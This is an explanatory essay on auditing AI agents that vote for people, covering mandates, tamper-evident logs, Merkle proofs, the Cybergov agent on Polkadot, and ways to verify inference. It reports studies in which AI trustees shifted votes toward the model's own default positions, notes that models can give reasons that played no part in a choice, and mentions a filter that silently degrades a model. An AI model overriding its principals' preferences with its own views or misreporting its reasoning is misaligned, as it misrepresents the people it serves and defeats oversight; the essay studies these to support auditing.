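The fund would estimate support for a proposal as the sum of *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over all investors, where *v*ᵢ is investor *i*'s share of the fund and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that the investor would support the proposal. If three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund and their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, estimated support is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.18, or 57%. The paper also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no first, which raises support to 70% in this example. It leaves open whether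 the fund should split its shares or vote them all with the majority. The same predictions could put 57%, 70% or 100% of the fund's shares behind the proposal, so an auditor needs the aggregation rule in writing.

To show a breach of the informed standard, an auditor would have to pay a sample of investors to study the proposal, ask for their votes and compare these with the model's predictions. Whoever chooses the reading material can also influence how they vote. Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest a cheaper check: collect investors' votes on existing proposals and see whether the model predicts them. Unless those investors study the material first, this tests whether the model predicts how they would vote today. The paper lists fidelity to preferences and the quality of preferences as separate aims, and the two can conflict.

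The proposal is untested. Its description of AI representatives as "incorruptible" is too generous, because an operator can change the model or its prompt, and the authors themselves warn of manipulation and bias. Until someone compares the representatives' votes with those of people who have done the reading, an operator can claim that any unpopular vote is an informed one.

### The principal's interests

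Investment advisers already vote under a legal duty to serve their clients' interests. This standard protects people from their own mistakes, and it suits cases where the interest is easy to define, such as the long-run return of a pension fund. To show a breach, an auditor needs a measure that the parties agreed on beforehand and evidence that, at the time of the vote, the other option would have done better on that measure. On many public questions, people disagree about which measure to use. Someone then has to choose one for the principal, and with a voting agent, the model may make that choice.

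Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested how models use this freedom. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four models vote for each of them. The proposals covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each proposal had a reworded version on which a yes vote meant the opposite. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

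One formula discounts the future. The model produces a score *u*ₜ for each of six five-year periods, numbered 0 to 5, and the total is

*U*(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

The researchers calculated this once for yes and once for no. The trustee votes yes if the yes total is higher, and otherwise no. When α is 1, all thirty years count equally, and when it is 0, only the first five count. The other formula uses just two scores:

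*U*(α) = α*u*(short term) + (1 − α)*u*(long term)

Here a high α favours the short term, the reverse of its effect in the discounting formula. An auditor who finds "α = 0.9" in a settings file has to know which formula it belongs to.

The value of α can decide a vote. Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its rejection at 75 and 50. Under the two-score formula, yes scores 70 − 15α and no scores 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes if α is below one half and no otherwise. As a delegate, Claude voted no.

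Across the contested topics, trustees that favoured the long term moved towards the model's *default lean*, the way it votes when it knows nothing about any principal.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the default lean | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On average across the models, the share of profiles supporting more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default lean on contested topics rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

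The argument for trustees rests on the topics where experts agree, on which agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles. But the models' default positions on these topics almost always matched the experts'. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models understood people's interests better or just moved towards positions they already favoured. GPT-4o mini, the smallest GPT model, was also inconsistent as a trustee. It supported raising tariffs on behalf of about 97% of the profiles, but also supported keeping them low on behalf of all the profiles.

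None of these votes was cast for a real person, so nobody can check whether the delegate predictions were accurate or whether the trustee served anyone's interests. The models are also old now, whereas Anthis and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may shift less, but in each pair that Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested, the larger model shifted more. Before running a trustee, an operator should have to show that its votes reflect something other than the model's default lean.

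### Matching the outcome instead of the vote

An auditor could also ignore individual votes and look at what the group decided. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative as one that leads to an equivalent collective outcome to the one the person herself would have brought about. Write π* for the behaviour of the real participants, π̃ for the behaviour of the group with agents in some or all of their places, τ for the decision procedure and *Q* for the payoffs that participants get from an outcome ω. The measure is

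max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π*, E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ )

where E is the expected value and *L* is the size of the gap. A perfect representative scores zero, even under the procedure and payoffs that make the gap largest.

The paper argues that copying each action is both "too strong" and "too weak" as a test. It is too strong because much of what a person says, including her style, has no effect on the result, and too weak because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

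In a simple ballot, the outcome test can miss many errors that a comparison of votes would catch. The fee motion carried by 800 votes, so one member's agent could vote the wrong way without changing the result. If 300 agents wrongly voted yes and 300 wrongly voted no, the total would be correct even though 600 members had the wrong vote. The test gets stricter as the auditor adds decision procedures to it. Under a rule that lets one member decide alone, her agent has to vote as she would to produce the right outcome.

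Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on groups of three to five people in Britain who wrote consensus statements with the help of an AI mediator. They trained models to write participants' comments on the mediator's draft. When a model replaced one person, the final statement hardly depended on how good the model was, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual comments. When models replaced the whole group, weak models did visibly worse. A poor agent can therefore look adequate if the auditor swaps in only one agent at a time. Another model estimated the payoffs. The researchers built their agents for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

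*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports a similar theoretical result for participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending: using artificial delegates for absent voters gave results in line with full turnout. This is encouraging for the overall outcome, but an absent resident still does not know whether her delegate voted as she would have.

An agent can also fail the outcome test by being too effective. In simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the group's budget closer to what their principals wanted. A principal might be delighted to win more than she could have in person, but the other participants would have reason to object.

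### Writing a mandate that an auditor can use

For most voting agents, the best way to check whether the agent did its job is to compare its votes with the principal's written instruction. The instruction itself is best tested against the vote the principal would cast today. If agents follow their instructions and principals still reject the votes, the sign-up form probably needs work. An agent should predict how the principal would vote if she were informed, or pursue her interests, only if she has agreed to that in writing. Advisers with a fiduciary duty must act in the client's interests regardless, but they can write down what they take those interests to be.

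All of this depends on a mandate that someone other than the agent can interpret. In HABERMOLT, a cautionary example, each agent keeps a free-text memory of its user and decides what to record and whether it knows enough to join a discussion. Users can edit the memory but cannot trace how a passage shaped a particular opinion. Longer memories did not produce more distinctive opinions, and in one discussion 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues recommend splitting the memory into separate entries so that users can see which contributions each entry shaped.

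There seems to be no standard form for voting mandates, but one for the fee-paying member might look like this:

| Part | Example entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fees and budgets, but not elections | Whether the agent should have voted at all |
| Standard | Follow these instructions, not your view of my interests | Which evidence counts as a breach |
| Priorities | 1. Keep the standard fee at $110 or less. 2. Keep the clubhouse open | Whether the vote served the higher priority |
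| Conflicts | If the priorities clash, follow the first. These rules outrank my past votes | Whether the agent settled the clash as she asked |
| Abstain or ask | If no rule fits, or a rule has two readings, ask me. If I don't reply in time, abstain | Whether it asked, and left her time to answer |
| Version and date | Version 3, 4 March 2026, replaces version 2 | Which text was in force |

The rule about past votes matters because models weigh past choices differently. Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT to follow written instructions when earlier choices pointed to a different lottery. An operator that switched models could therefore change members' votes without changing their mandates.

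Abstention needs a rule because it can change the result. If 801 of the 5,400 yes voters had abstained on the fee, the motion would have failed by one vote. The auditor should use the version and date to judge each vote by the text in force when the agent cast it, so that a later edit cannot change whether an earlier vote was correct.

Suppose a member's whole mandate to her voting agent is "Keep membership affordable." A motion would raise the standard fee from $100 to $120 and cut it to $50 for members on low incomes. Of the 10,000 members, 2,500 qualify for the lower fee, and she does not. If "affordable" refers to what an ordinary member pays, the agent should vote no, because three-quarters of the members would pay 20% more. If it means that people with little money can still join, the agent should vote yes, because their fee would halve. Total income would rise only slightly, from $1,000,000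 to $1,025,000, so the agent can't use the effect on income to decide between the two readings.

An auditor can test whether a mandate is ambiguous by giving it and the motion to two reviewers who do not know how the agent voted. If they reach opposite answers and can both defend them, the auditor should record the mandate as ambiguous, not the vote as wrong. The member can then choose between the two readings. Under the longer mandate in the table, the agent votes no, because $120 is above her limit for the standard fee and the discount for others does not change that.

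An ambiguous instruction does the most harm when many members give it. Suppose 1,000 members wrote the same sentence, and their agents all ran on one model that interpreted it as support for the motion. If the motion passed by 5,400 votes to 4,600, it would have failed by 5,600 to 4,400 under the other interpretation, and no agent would have broken its mandate in either case.

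## Keeping a record that cannot be quietly changed

A dated mandate helps an auditor only if nobody has rewritten it since the vote. Operators usually keep the mandates and the agents' output on their own servers, and they have a motive to alter them after a disputed result. Operators should therefore make a full record of each vote at the time and publish enough for outsiders to detect later changes.

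### What to record for each vote

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Mandate, with version and date | To judge the vote by the instructions in force at the time |
| Proposal text exactly as the agent received it | The published text may have changed since, or other software may have shortened it first |
| Copies of any other sources the agent read | Web pages change, and one may have contained text written to manipulate the agent |
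| Model version, settings and full prompt | To repeat the decision, and to find every other vote that a faulty version cast |
| Raw output | To see what the agent chose before a program turned the choice into a ballot |
| Stated reason | To spot misreadings, such as taking the repeal of a fee limit for a fee cut |
| Ballot sent | To catch a program that submits "option 2" when option 2 has changed its meaning |
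| Receipt from the voting system | To confirm that the ballot arrived, and when |

The model's stated reason for a vote is the weakest evidence in the record, because a model can write a plausible explanation that played no part in its choice. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the operator should record the exact version as well as the name. Proving that this version produced the vote takes further evidence.

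Proposals can change while people are voting on them. Polkassembly, a site for discussing the Polkadot blockchain's governance, asked Polkadot's treasury to fund a feature that would show voters the latest version of each proposal document and keep older versions available. For an audit, the operator has to save its own copy of the text the agent read, because that version may have been on the page for only an hour.

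The agent should record everything up to its decision before it sends the ballot, and add the receipt afterwards. If the operator can fill in the reasons once the result is known, it can choose reasons that suit the result.

### How a transparency log works

A *transparency log* is a public record to which an operator can add entries, and in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion. It depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Votes on Cardano, another blockchain, can link to a supporting document. Cardano records the document's hash with the link, so readers can tell if the document has changed.

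An operator could publish a separate hash for every vote record, but checking that the whole list had stayed the same would mean downloading all of it. A *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, condenses the list into a single hash. Suppose the log holds four vote records, A, B, C and D. Writing H for the hash function, the operator first hashes each record:

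*a* = H(A), *b* = H(B), *c* = H(C), *d* = H(D)

It then hashes the results in pairs, and the pairs together:

*ab* = H(*a*, *b*), *cd* = H(*c*, *d*), root = H(*ab*, *cd*)

A change to any record changes its hash, then the hash of the pair it belongs to, and finally the root. Real logs also add one marker to records and another to pairs before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

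The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a *signed tree head*. Anyone who keeps a copy can later show what the operator had committed to at that moment.

A member can now ask for an *inclusion proof*, which shows that her record is in the log without showing her anyone else's record. If her record is C, the operator sends her *d* and *ab*. She computes *c* from her own copy of the record, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd* to get the root. If her result matches the signed root, the log contains her record exactly as she has it.

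The proof stays small as the log grows, because each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. In the organisation that voted on its membership fee, 10,000 agents produce 10,000 entries. The tree needs 14 levels to hold them, since 13 would hold only 8,192, so an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 448 bytes, less than a short email. In the usual layout, the right-hand edge of the tree is shallower, so proofs for the last 16 entries need only eight hashes each. With a million votes in the log, a proof would need at most 20 hashes.

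To check that the operator has not changed older entries, an auditor needs a *consistency proof*, which links an old tree head to a new one. An inclusion proof does not show this. Suppose two more records, E and F, join the four above. The new root is H(old root, *ef*), where *ef* is the hash of the new pair. An auditor who kept the old root needs only *ef* to recompute the new one. If the operator had altered A, B, C or D, the auditor's result would not match the operator's new root.

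When the old log does not form a complete subtree of the new tree, the auditor has to rebuild both roots. If the log grows from three records to four, the operator sends *ab*, *c* and *d*. The old root should equal H(*ab*, *c*), and the new root H(*ab*, H(*c*, *d*)). The same hashes have to produce both roots, so the operator cannot use one version of the early records for the old root and another for the new. A consistency proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 15 hashes, whatever the size of the earlier log.

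Suppose the fee motion carries, and the operator then discovers that 500 agents misread it and quietly edits those members' mandates to make the yes votes look right. The edits change the root, and anyone who kept the tree head from the close of voting will find that the new log does not extend the old one. The mismatch does not show which records the operator changed, so somebody also needs a copy of the individual hashes.

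Researchers have also proposed Merkle trees for liquid democracy, in which one delegate can pass votes on to another. Tracing these chains of delegation for a large group costs too much to do on a blockchain. In *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, Hartnell and Battaglia (2024) suggest that several operators trace the chains separately and each submit the Merkle root of the resulting voting weights. In their example, the blockchain accepts a root if at least three of five operators submit the same one. Voters can then use short proofs to claim their weight, which would let members check how many votes a delegate holds. A log of how each agent made its decisions would extend the technique, and the best model for such a log comes from web security.

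### Different logs for different people

A dishonest operator can pass both kinds of proof by keeping two logs. Suppose a member's mandate calls for a no, but her agent votes yes. The operator shows her a log in which her ballot is a no, and shows the auditor another in which it is a yes. Each log has its own tree, and all its proofs are valid. Engineers call this a *split view*. If the member and the auditor compared tree heads, they would find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, which is proof of cheating that anyone can check. But few members will think to make this comparison.

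Independent *witnesses* can compare tree heads on the members' behalf. A witness remembers the last tree head it saw from a log. When the operator issues a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. The members' software then rejects any tree head that lacks enough witness signatures. Witnesses handle only tree heads and proofs, so they never see a vote, and the work is light enough for a university, a members' committee or a competing operator.

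The number of signatures the software requires determines how many witnesses the operator must corrupt to get two conflicting tree heads accepted. If there are *n* witnesses and the software requires *k* signatures, the two tree heads need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness will not do. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, the operator has to corrupt only one, who signs both versions while two of the honest witnesses sign one version and two sign the other. With a threshold of four, it has to corrupt three. With a threshold of two, it can show different versions to separate pairs of honest witnesses without corrupting anyone. A higher threshold makes cheating harder, but a threshold of four stops the log from publishing if two of the five witnesses are offline.

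### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses logs of this kind. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency and published its technical standard in 2013. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, originally up to 24 hours. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018. Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox began enforcing one on desktop computers in 2025.

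In 2015 Google used the logs to find certificates for its own domain that the security company Symantec had issued without permission. After further problems, the main browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Other publicly logged errors took much longer to come to light. From February 2024, the Croatian authority Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's consent. The certificates were in the public logs, but the problem did not become widely known until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had failed. If a company with a security department can miss false certificates for one of its best-known addresses, a member of a club will not notice one wrong vote in a log. Her software would have to check her entries and alert her to anything unexpected.

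Certificate Transparency log operators are moving to a design that serves the tree as ordinary files, which are cheaper to store and copy. Let's Encrypt, which issues more certificates than any other authority, adopted it and scheduled its older logs to close in February 2026. Protection against split views is still incomplete. An early plan for browsers and websites to exchange tree heads never came into general use. Chrome instead checks a small sample of the certificates its users encounter against the logs. Some newer systems, such as Sigsum, which logs signatures on software and other files, build in witnesses from the start.

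Browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates gave certificate authorities a strong reason to cooperate. An organisation could give the operators of voting agents a similar reason by having its voting system reject any ballot without a log's signed promise to record it. Operators would then have to log a vote before it could count. The organisation would need more than one log, though, because if its only log failed on the last day of voting, thousands of ballots could be rejected.

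### Cybergov's public votes

Cybergov, a voting agent on Polkadot, has already applied some of these ideas to real votes. Polkadot's token holders vote on matters including how to spend a common treasury. The Web3 Foundation, which supports the network, lent voting power to selected delegates through a programme called Decentralized Voices. Cybergov was in the programme's fifth group of delegates, which had started work by early September 2025 with 12 delegations on Polkadot, according to *Polkadot Digest 2 Sep 2025* (2025).

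In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, his application to the programme, Karim Jedda described a panel of three language models with different priorities, named after the computers in the anime series *Evangelion*. Balthazar's priority is Polkadot's long-term growth and market position. Caspar's is the health of its treasury and developer community over the short to medium term, and Melchior's is security and decentralisation. The system votes for or against a proposal only if at least two of the three agree, and otherwise abstains. The Foundation is the principal because the votes belong to it, but Jedda wrote the instructions.

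His technical account, *Cybergov V0*, explains the panel with an argument about juries. If each model is right with a probability *p* above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A panel of models that are each right 60% of the time would be right 64.8% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because the three models have different aims, so they are not really answering the same question, and they all read a text that another model has tidied up. If that model drops an important detail, all three miss it.

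Jedda's servers look for new proposals every hour, download the text and have a "neutral" model clean it and answer some simple questions about it. A server at GitHub, the code-hosting company, then runs the public voting code, which collects the three models' votes and reasons. The program hashes the inputs and outputs and lists them in a file called a manifest, which also identifies the version of the code. It then hashes the manifest. GitHub's public log of the run displays that hash, and Cybergov submits it to Polkadot in the same transaction as the vote. A comment on the proposal's page then gives the reasons and links to the files.

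An outsider can check a vote by working backwards from it. She reads the hash on the blockchain, downloads the manifest, and checks that the two match. She then hashes each file listed in the manifest, finds the GitHub run with the same hash, and applies the two-of-three rule to the models' answers to see whether it gives the vote that Cybergov cast. Jedda cannot show different hashes to different people because Polkadot's users all share one history, so the blockchain serves the same purpose as the witnesses. The outsider can also find missing votes by comparing the list of all referendums with the list of Cybergov's votes.

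She cannot tell from the hashes whether the saved text is what the proposer wrote. Jedda says that if he forged the models' inputs, it would be visible. That is true if somebody has an independent copy of the proposal from that day, but if he altered the text before the program hashed it, every hash would still match. Cybergov avoids part of the problem by ignoring linked documents, which can change or disappear, and by abstaining when a proposal depends heavily on them. This makes its votes easier to audit but possibly less informed, because budgets and milestones are often in those documents, as one forum user pointed out.

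She also cannot rule out that an operator tested a proposal privately before the public run. The code is free for anyone to use, so an operator could try the proposal on a private machine and adjust the instructions first. Jedda argues that consecutive numbers on the public GitHub runs would show that he had not repeated a run until he liked the answer, but they would not reveal private tests. Nothing suggests that Jedda ran any. An operator could make such testing harder by finalizing the instructions before the proposal appears.

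Cybergov's instructions to its models changed at some point. The comments from its practice run on a test proposal, *AGI achieved on-chain*, appear on a test site under an unrelated discussion, *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. In these comments, Caspar and Melchior have swapped the roles given in the application. Melchior's role is to help Polkadot thrive and encourage developers, while Caspar's is to help it outlive everyone. An auditor who relied on the application would judge two of the three models by the wrong mandate. The auditor should be able to find the right one through the code version recorded in the manifest.

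Links cause a similar problem because the public comments always link to the files from the latest vote. Anyone can publicly request a new vote if the models seem to have made a mistake, and after that vote an older comment may lead to evidence for a different decision. *Cybergov V0* acknowledges this and says it will be fixed. Jedda's application proposed storing the files on IPFS, a network where a file's address depends on its hash, so a changed file gets a new address, but the working version uses ordinary cloud storage. The hash on the blockchain would still reveal that a file had been replaced, but it could not be used to recover the original.

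One of Cybergov's votes shows how useful the saved input could be. All three models abstained on a proposal that its author had submitted by mistake. In its comment, Cybergov explained that they abstained because the proposal asked for no money and only pointed to a corrected version. Another voter on the same page voted against it, "as requested by the proposer". The proposal failed by about 30.7 million tokens to 10, according to Subsquare's *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*. An auditor could check the saved text to see whether the models had received the author's request. If they had, they abstained despite it; if not, the system lacked information that a human voter had. The vote was easy either way, so it reveals little about how the panel handles expensive or disputed spending.

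Most replies to Jedda's plans were friendly. One forum user had doubts about the data the models would see and the choice of models. Another asked whether he could override a vote if important information came out later. Polkadot's delegates were harsher about Clarys.AI, a tool that analyses proposals but does not vote. In the comments on the tool's funding request, *Resubmission*, the delegate group TruthDAO wrote that AI did not yet seem able to support sound decisions, and 93% of the vote went against the request. Some objections concerned the price and the company's claims about savings.

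Blockchain News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* reports that the fifth group of delegates was the last for now. Polkassembly, which carried Cybergov's comment on the mistaken proposal, has become a read-only archive. GitHub normally keeps the logs of public runs for 90 days at most. The hashes on the blockchain will probably outlast the files they refer to, and a hash without its file is useless to an auditor. The organisation that holds the vote should therefore keep its own copies of the files until the deadline for disputing the result has passed.

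Steward, a small project on the Somnia blockchain, runs more of the process on the chain itself. Its on-chain program sends the proposal and the voting criteria to the network's own language-model service and waits for the answer before voting. Both the request and the result are public, so the operator has less opportunity to alter the text before it reaches the model.

### Secrecy and vote selling

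Cybergov can publish everything because it is a single delegate that votes in public. US mutual funds also disclose their votes. A members' association that used the same kind of log for 10,000 personal agents would expose its members to pressure. A committee that wanted the higher fee could look up who had voted against it. A buyer could pay for a vote and ask for the inclusion proof as a receipt. Published mandates would help him more, because he could pay a member once to adopt a standing instruction and then check occasionally that she had kept it.

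The operator can hide the records and still fix their contents by publishing a *commitment*. It takes the record *m*, picks a random number *r* of 32 bytes, and publishes

*C* = H(*r*, *m*)

The log then contains commitments instead of readable records, and both kinds of proof work as before. To open a commitment, the operator gives *m* and *r* to the auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with *C*. The operator cannot find another record that fits the same *C*, and outsiders cannot work out *m* from *C*.

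The random number is essential because a vote has few possible values. If the operator published H("yes") or H("no"), anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The operator should also commit to each part of the record separately, so that an auditor who needs a member's mandate and vote can see them without reading the private messages from which her agent learned her views.

In the fee vote, the operator would publish 10,000 commitments and a signed tree head by the close of voting. The auditor would then draw perhaps 200 entries at random, and the operator would have to open all of them. The draw has to come after the tree head is public, so that the operator cannot prepare clean records for the entries it expects to open. Any entry it could not open should count as a failure, or the operator could claim to have lost the random numbers for the votes it wanted to hide. The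 other 9,800 records would stay secret, but the auditor would learn how 200 members voted and would need a duty of confidentiality.

Commitments do not prevent vote selling, because a member who has her own *r* can open the commitment for a buyer as easily as for an auditor. But if only the operator has *r*, the member cannot check her own record independently. The log may also reveal who voted and when, even if it hides how they voted.

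Cryptographers have some ways to keep a vote buyer from confirming how a member's ballot was cast. The operator can give the member a proof that she could have forged herself. She knows she didn't forge it, so it convinces her, but a buyer has no reason to trust it. MACI, a voting system based on an idea that Vitalik Buterin published in 2019, lets a voter secretly replace the key that signs her votes, so a buyer cannot tell whether the vote he paid for still counts. A coordinator can read the votes but has to prove that the count is correct. Hartnell and Battaglia suggest counting votes inside protected hardware that hides individual choices even from the machine's owner. None of these methods works if the buyer takes over the member's account or watches her write her mandate.

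### What an intact log can still hide

A log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. An operator could record that the agent read the full proposal when it had read only the title, and every later proof that the log was unchanged would still be valid. The auditor should look for evidence that the operator did not produce. The member can keep her own signed copy of her mandate, the organisation can supply the official text of the motion, and the voting system can sign the receipts. If the log records a no vote for a member and the voting system's receipt records a yes, one of them is wrong, even if the log's hashes are valid.

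Omissions are harder to find. If 10,000 ballots reached the voting system but the log has only 9,700 entries, the auditor can match the entries against the list of members and identify the missing 300. There is no such list for runs that an operator threw away. An operator might have run an agent three times, got two noes and then a yes, and logged only the yes. There is also no list of web pages that the agent read but the software did not save.

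Even a true and complete entry may record a vote that the member it was cast for would reject. The entry for the member who fell out with the committee after telling her agent to follow it would contain no errors, and the auditor would have to ask her to learn that she would have voted no.

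## Checking that the declared software produced the vote

An operator can record one model in its log while running a cheaper one on its server. To check whether the declared software produced the ballot from the recorded mandate and proposal, an auditor can rerun the decision, ask for a statement signed by the hardware, ask for a mathematical proof of the computation, or test the service statistically. All four methods come from general work on AI services. Researchers have proposed the first three for DAO votes, but there is little sign that operators of voting agents routinely use any of the four.

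As well as naming the model, the operator should declare any program that alters text on its way in or out. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a classifier that Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its Fable model. If the classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, it would silently degrade the model's behaviour. A voting service could add a similar filter for certain proposals, and an auditor who checked only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would miss it.

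### Running the decision again

The simplest check is to give the same model the same input and see whether it votes the same way. The auditor needs the saved mandate, proposal, prompt and settings, and access to the model. Each run takes about as much computation as the original decision. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model on a separate computer and doesn't have to trust the operator. With a closed model, the auditor has to trust the provider to serve the same version again. OpenAI does return a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help users track changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

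Even the right model may give different replies to the same prompt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply.

In practice, the same software sometimes gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round their results and the order of additions then matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to the AI company Thinking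 Machines Lab. A member's vote could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order of arithmetic operations fixed whatever the batch. It produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the speed penalty for an early version at about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, keeps the fast software and applies a slower check-and-redo step only to requests that need repeatable results. That would suit a provider for whom votes are a tiny part of the traffic. In either case, the operator has to use the repeatable software for the original vote, because nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded batch afterwards.

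Without such software, the auditor can re-run the decision many times and compare how often each vote occurs. Suppose the log shows that two agents each voted no. In 20 re-runs, the first agent votes yes every time and the second votes yes 11 times.

If the first agent is honest and votes no with probability *q*, the chance of a logged no followed by 20 yes votes is

*q*(1 − *q*)²⁰

This probability is largest when *q* is 1/21, and even then it is only about 1.8%. Something probably differed between the original run and the re-runs, and an auditor can narrow down what by checking the raw output in the log. If the raw output is yes, the program that submits ballots changed the vote. If it is no, the original run probably used a different model, prompt or proposal text. Neither finding proves that anyone cheated.

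The auditor also has to allow for the number of agents tested. Among 200 honest agents that each vote no about 5% of the time, three or four would show this pattern by chance. The auditor can then run the suspicious agent another 200 times. If it votes yes in all 220 re-runs, an honest agent would produce that record at most about once in 600 times.

The second agent's result is consistent with a yes probability anywhere from about 32% to 77%, so neither a logged no nor a logged yes would be surprising, and the re-runs cannot show whether the declared software cast this vote. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but has a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. The auditor should report that the model and the mandate together did not determine how the agent would vote. An operator could also exploit this by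 discarding unwanted runs. If each run has a 55% chance of a yes, three runs will produce at least one yes 91% of the time.

Recording the seed closes most of that gap. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, and reusing it makes those choices nearly repeatable. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those of a trusted run that uses the same seed, allowing for small numerical differences. It could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight within 300 tokens. A bare yes or no is only one token, so most of the evidence would come from the reasons the agent writes. The seed should come from a public random draw after the mandates are final, because otherwise the operator could try different seeds until one produced the vote it wanted.

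Several parties can share the re-running. Hartnell and Battaglia suggest that DAO operators all run one fixed, public model, accept scores that agree to within 0.01 and take the median. This works for scores but not directly for votes, because scores of 0.496 and 0.504 agree under this rule but fall on opposite sides of one half. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "optimistic" systems, in which a result stands unless somebody re-runs it and challenges it within a set period. These systems need only one honest challenger, and an organisation can usually wait a few days for challenges before acting on a vote. But a challenger has to see the mandate, which is a problem if the ballot is secret.

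### Hardware attestation

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes the code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared software. To link the hash to the published source code, someone independent must be able to build the program from that code and get the same hash.

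For a vote, the measurement should also cover the model's weights, and the protected program should sign a record that links the mandate, the proposal and the ballot. Without that record, the attestation shows that the right program was running but not that it produced this ballot. The operator could also give the program a false proposal, so the organisation should sign the official text and the program should reject any other. Cybergov's public runs on GitHub give a weaker form of this assurance, in which GitHub, rather than a chip, confirms what code ran.

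The method is fast enough for everyday use, and Xia and colleagues call it the most widely adopted of the methods they compare. The early environments they describe had only about 90 MB of protected memory, far too little for a large language model, but newer hardware such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor can protect much more. One of their examples, bAI Fund, runs an AI agent's fund operations entirely inside such environments. Managing a fund is similar to a voting agent's work, but the example doesn't show that anyone has audited votes this way.

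The auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys, chip design and firmware. Attackers have extracted secrets from some processors through side channels, such as how long an operation takes or how it uses memory. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the H100's stated protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Locking the server room helps against outsiders, but in a vote audit the suspect may be the operator, who has physical access to the machine. An auditor should therefore prefer a machine in the data centre of a third party with no interest in the result.

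### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust the chip. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying its inputs by large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking such a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose a server multiplies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6) and returns (16, 39). The checker has secretly chosen two random numbers, 7 and 2, and used them to combine the rows in advance:

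7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15)

She then compares two sums:

20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190

7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190

The two sums match. If the server had returned (16, 40), the second sum would have been 192. With thousands of rows, one combined row replaces thousands of separate calculations. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*, a wrong answer passes the check with probability at most 1/*p*.

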